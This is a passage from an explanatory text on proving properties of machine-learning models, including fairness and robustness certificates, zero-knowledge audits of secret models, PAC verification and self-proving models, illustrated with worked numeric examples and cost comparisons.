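Suppose a bank calculates a score of 3u + 4v + 5g − 30, where u is income and v is savings, both in suitable units, and g is 1 for one group of customers and 0 for the other. It grants a loan if the score is positive. A customer with u = 6 and v = 8 scores 20 if g = 0 and 25 if g = 1. Moving the point (u, v) a distance of 1 changes the score by at most 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. The customer is therefore 4 away from rejection if g = 0 and 5 away if g = 1. The certificate is the smaller number, 4, so the bank would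 also approve anyone in either group whose u and v are less than 4 away from this customer's.

A customer with u = 2 and v = 5 scores −4 if g = 0 and 1 if g = 1. The decision depends on the group alone, so no distance above zero satisfies the definition.

Yadav and colleagues' system works on neural networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides its inputs into regions with flat borders and applies a linear formula in each one. The certification algorithm starts in the region containing the customer's input and checks the nearest border. If the decision stays the same on the other side, it adds the neighbouring region's borders to its list and moves on to the next nearest. It stops at the first border where the decision changes. The number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network, but the proof only has to cover the ones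 the search visited.

To make the proof easier to compute, the algorithm measures the distance to the infinite plane containing a border rather than to the border itself. If a border runs from (3, 4) to (3, 8) and the customer is at (0, 0), the true distance is 5, but the distance to the line containing the border is only 3. The certified fairness may therefore be lower than the model's actual fairness, but never higher. On a standard set of German credit records, making a certificate and its proof took an average of 1.17 minutes on an ordinary processor, and the result was 43.5 kilobytes.

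Without the group variable, the same calculation measures robustness, meaning how much an input can change before the decision does. The hospital might learn that a model recommends 40 mg for every creatinine level from 0.65 to 0.75. That would cover small measurement errors, but not the nurse's mistake of typing 0.7 instead of 1.4. A robustness certificate can also rule out a backdoor near a particular input. If the bank's decision is the same for every loan amount within 50 of 20,000, asking for 20,013 can't change it.

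These certificates don't show that the decision is right. A model that recommends 40 mg to everyone is perfectly fair and perfectly robust by these definitions. The certificates also depend on how similarity is measured. If the bank's model uses postcodes and the two groups live in different places, the model can treat the groups very differently and still get good certificates, because customers with different postcodes don't count as similar.

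*FairZK* (2025) proves a limit on the unfairness of a whole model. It calculates the limit from the weights and summary information about the inputs, so it doesn't need a test dataset or a proof for each case. The limit depends partly on the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a difference between two inputs. If two applicants' data differ by 0.1 and a network's two layers stretch differences by at most 2 and 3, the applicants' scores differ by at most 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6, since ReLU never increases a difference. The system proved a limit for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The limit can be much higher than the actual unfairness, so a high limit doesn't show that a model is unfair.

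### Auditing a recommender with secret data

Twitter published much of its ranking code in 2023 but not the trained weights, so outsiders could read how the program combined its scores but couldn't check how it would rank a given post.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents ZKAudit, a system for questions about models like this. The platform publishes hashes of its training data and weights, and proves that it trained those weights honestly on that data. An outsider then sends an audit function, a program that takes the data and weights as input, and the platform returns the output with a proof. The outsider learns nothing else about the data or the weights.

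Suppose a platform claims that its ranking ignores the author's political party. A regulator could write a function that scores 1,000 pairs of posts that differ only in the author's party and returns the average difference in score. Another function could count the training examples that came from each party's supporters.

The training proof is the slowest part to produce. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, it takes 328 seconds per training step for an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, but checking it takes 6 milliseconds. A regulator who only wants to know how the finished model behaves could skip the training proof. ZKAudit draws its random numbers from a public source, which stops the platform from choosing a convenient order for the training data. It doesn't protect against data that was manipulated before the platform committed to it, and it reveals the model's architecture.

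An audit of the ranking model can also miss what users see, because the platform may remove some posts before the model ranks them or use a different model for some users. To rule this out, the regulator would need proofs of provenance for the feeds, covering the filters as well as the ranking.

### Checking that a model is close to the best of its kind

A test score doesn't show whether a better model was possible. An error rate of 12% may be excellent if the problem is hard, or poor if a similar model could achieve 3%.

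A proof of correct training can't settle this either, so Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, define a different kind of proof, PAC verification, after the "probably approximately correct" model of learning. Let L(h) be the probability that a model h is wrong on a random case from the population. The model is good enough if

L(h) ≤ L* + ε

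where L* is the lowest error rate in a given class of models and ε is a small allowance. With an honest prover, the verifier should end up with such a model with high probability. With a dishonest one, it should almost always either reject or still end up with a model that is good enough. The verifier has some random cases of its own, and the protocol is useful if it needs fewer of them than it would take to train a model.

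The hospital can estimate L(h) by testing the model on its own patients. L* is much harder to estimate, because the class may contain infinitely many models. The prover helps by showing that no model in the class can do much better than h, like a dual certificate does for delivery plans.

Suppose the models in the class give the higher of two doses to every patient who weighs at least t kilograms, and differ only in t. The company's rule is wrong for 12% of patients. To show that no other cut-off is much better, the company points to two groups:

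- 10% of patients weigh less than 60 kg but need the higher dose.
- 10% weigh at least 80 kg but need the lower one.

Any cut-off of 60 kg or more gives the wrong dose to everyone in the first group, and any lower cut-off gives the wrong dose to everyone in the second. Every rule in the class is therefore wrong for at least 10% of patients. If the hospital knows the correct dose for 1,000 random patients, it can estimate each of these percentages to within about 2 points. It can then conclude that the company's rule is at most 6 points worse than the best one, since the company's rule could be wrong for as many as 14% of patients and the best rule for as few as 8%.

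Verifying a rule takes fewer cases than learning it when the rule has many cut-offs, say one for each of d types of patient. The number of cases needed to learn such a rule grows in proportion to d. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a verifier needs only about √d, apart from logarithmic factors. If d is 10,000, √d is 100. The prover sends a pair of groups for each cut-off, with their claimed sizes. The verifier tests whether the list as a whole fits its sample, which takes far fewer cases than estimating every size separately. The guarantee is looser than the one above, because the accepted rule may have up to twice the lowest possible error rate, plus ε. Learning a rule to that looser standard without help still takes about d cases.

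Another of their protocols lets the verifier use data that is easier to collect. For some classes, including decision trees, a learner is thought to need answers to questions it chooses, such as the results of specially designed experiments. The verifier has only random cases, so it asks the prover to do the experiments and mixes in questions whose answers it already knows. A prover that makes up results risks getting one of those known questions wrong.

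The savings have limits. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which verifying takes about as many cases as learning. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2022) prove that a verifier always needs on the order of √d/ε² random cases, where d now measures the complexity of the class. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops general tools and protocols for more classes, but these classes contain mathematically simple functions, not large neural networks. The verifier also ends up holding the model, so the dosing company couldn't use these protocols as they stand. Even the best model in a class may be bad. If the right dose depends on kidney function, proving that a rule is the best cut-off by weight is of little use.

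### Models that prove each answer

Even with all these proofs, a hospital that knows its model is right in 95% of cases can't tell which 5% of doses are wrong. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train models to solve this problem for tasks where a correct answer has a precise definition. Someone first writes a verifier program for the task and proves that it is sound. The model then gives an answer and attempts a proof of its correctness, which the verifier checks, if necessary over several rounds of questions.

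A model's verifiability β is the share of random inputs for which it gives an answer and convinces the verifier. If the verifier's soundness error is s, at least a fraction β − s of the model's answers must be correct.

Like a test score, β is an average and may be much lower for unusual inputs. But s holds for every input, whatever the prover does. If a model for adults receives a child's data, it may more often fail to prove its answer, but a wrong answer is no more likely to get past the verifier. The user doesn't have to know how the developers trained the model, or even which model answered. The weights can stay secret because the verifier never needs them.

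Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30 it is 6, and the model can prove this with the numbers −1 and 3, because

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side, so it can't be larger than 6, and the soundness error is zero. If the model answered 3, it could not supply a proof, since no integer combination of 84 and 30 gives 3.

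They trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

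In the reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own proofs and learned from those the verifier accepted. This took millions of iterations, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. The intermediate steps in the last row come from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the two numbers. The model also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than its training examples showed, so it had learned to do more than copy those examples.

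Out of 1,000 pairs, the last model proves about 960 answers, gets about 26 right without a valid proof, and gets about 14 wrong. The model trained only on answers makes about two mistakes, but its user can't tell where they are. The user of the self-proving model can rely completely on the 960 proved answers but has to solve the other 40 problems another way.

Many developers now train language models with rewards from automatic checkers, a method closely related to the reinforcement learning used by Amit and colleagues. This training can improve a model's average performance, but users get a guarantee about their own answer only if they run a sound verifier on it.

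### Which recommendations can have a verifier

A task needs a definition of "correct" that a program can check with the model's help. A delivery plan has one if the firm can write down its costs and limits, and software has one if it comes with a formal specification. Many answers may be correct, and the verifier can also accept answers that are close enough, such as a plan that earns within 2% of the best possible amount. In theory, very many tasks qualify because of the IP = PSPACE result. In practice, the model has to learn to produce the proofs, and Amit and colleagues' methods require a separate model for each task.

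Calculation on the measurements can't establish whether 40 mg is the best dose for the hospital's patient, because that depends on how the patient's body will respond. It also can't establish whether a customer will enjoy a film or a borrower will repay a loan. A verifier could check parts of the recommendation, such as whether the dose follows from a published formula, stays below the licensed maximum and doesn't conflict with the patient's other drugs. For the rest, the hospital has to rely on the model's tested accuracy for similar patients and a proof that the tested model gave the answer.

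Researchers have also trained the verifiers, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). This could extend the method to tasks for which nobody can write a checking program. But people would then have to measure the trained verifier's error rate, and the result would again be an average.

### The claims compared

The costs in this table come from different machines and models, so they only indicate the scale.

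| Claim | Average or single case | What the user must trust, besides the proof system | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reaches this score on a published test | Average | The company didn't train on the test or select a model to fit it | About $8 for 1,000 one-token answers from a 400-billion-parameter model |
| The model reaches this score on a test chosen after the commitment | Average | The auditor chose representative cases and kept them secret | 41–59 seconds per 512 tokens for 1.1–1.5 billion parameters |
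| Similar people get the same decision | Single case | The measure of similarity | 1.17 minutes for a small network |
| The model's unfairness stays below a limit | Average | The summary of the inputs | 343 seconds for 47 million parameters |
| An audit function returns this result | Depends on the function | The function and the committed data | 328 seconds per training step for 3.5 million parameters, plus the audit itself |
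| The model is nearly the best in its class | Average | The user's own sample, and that the class contains a good model | About √d cases instead of d, for some simple classes |
| The answer is correct | Single case | The definition of "correct" | Training a model for the task; checking takes a few operations for common divisors |
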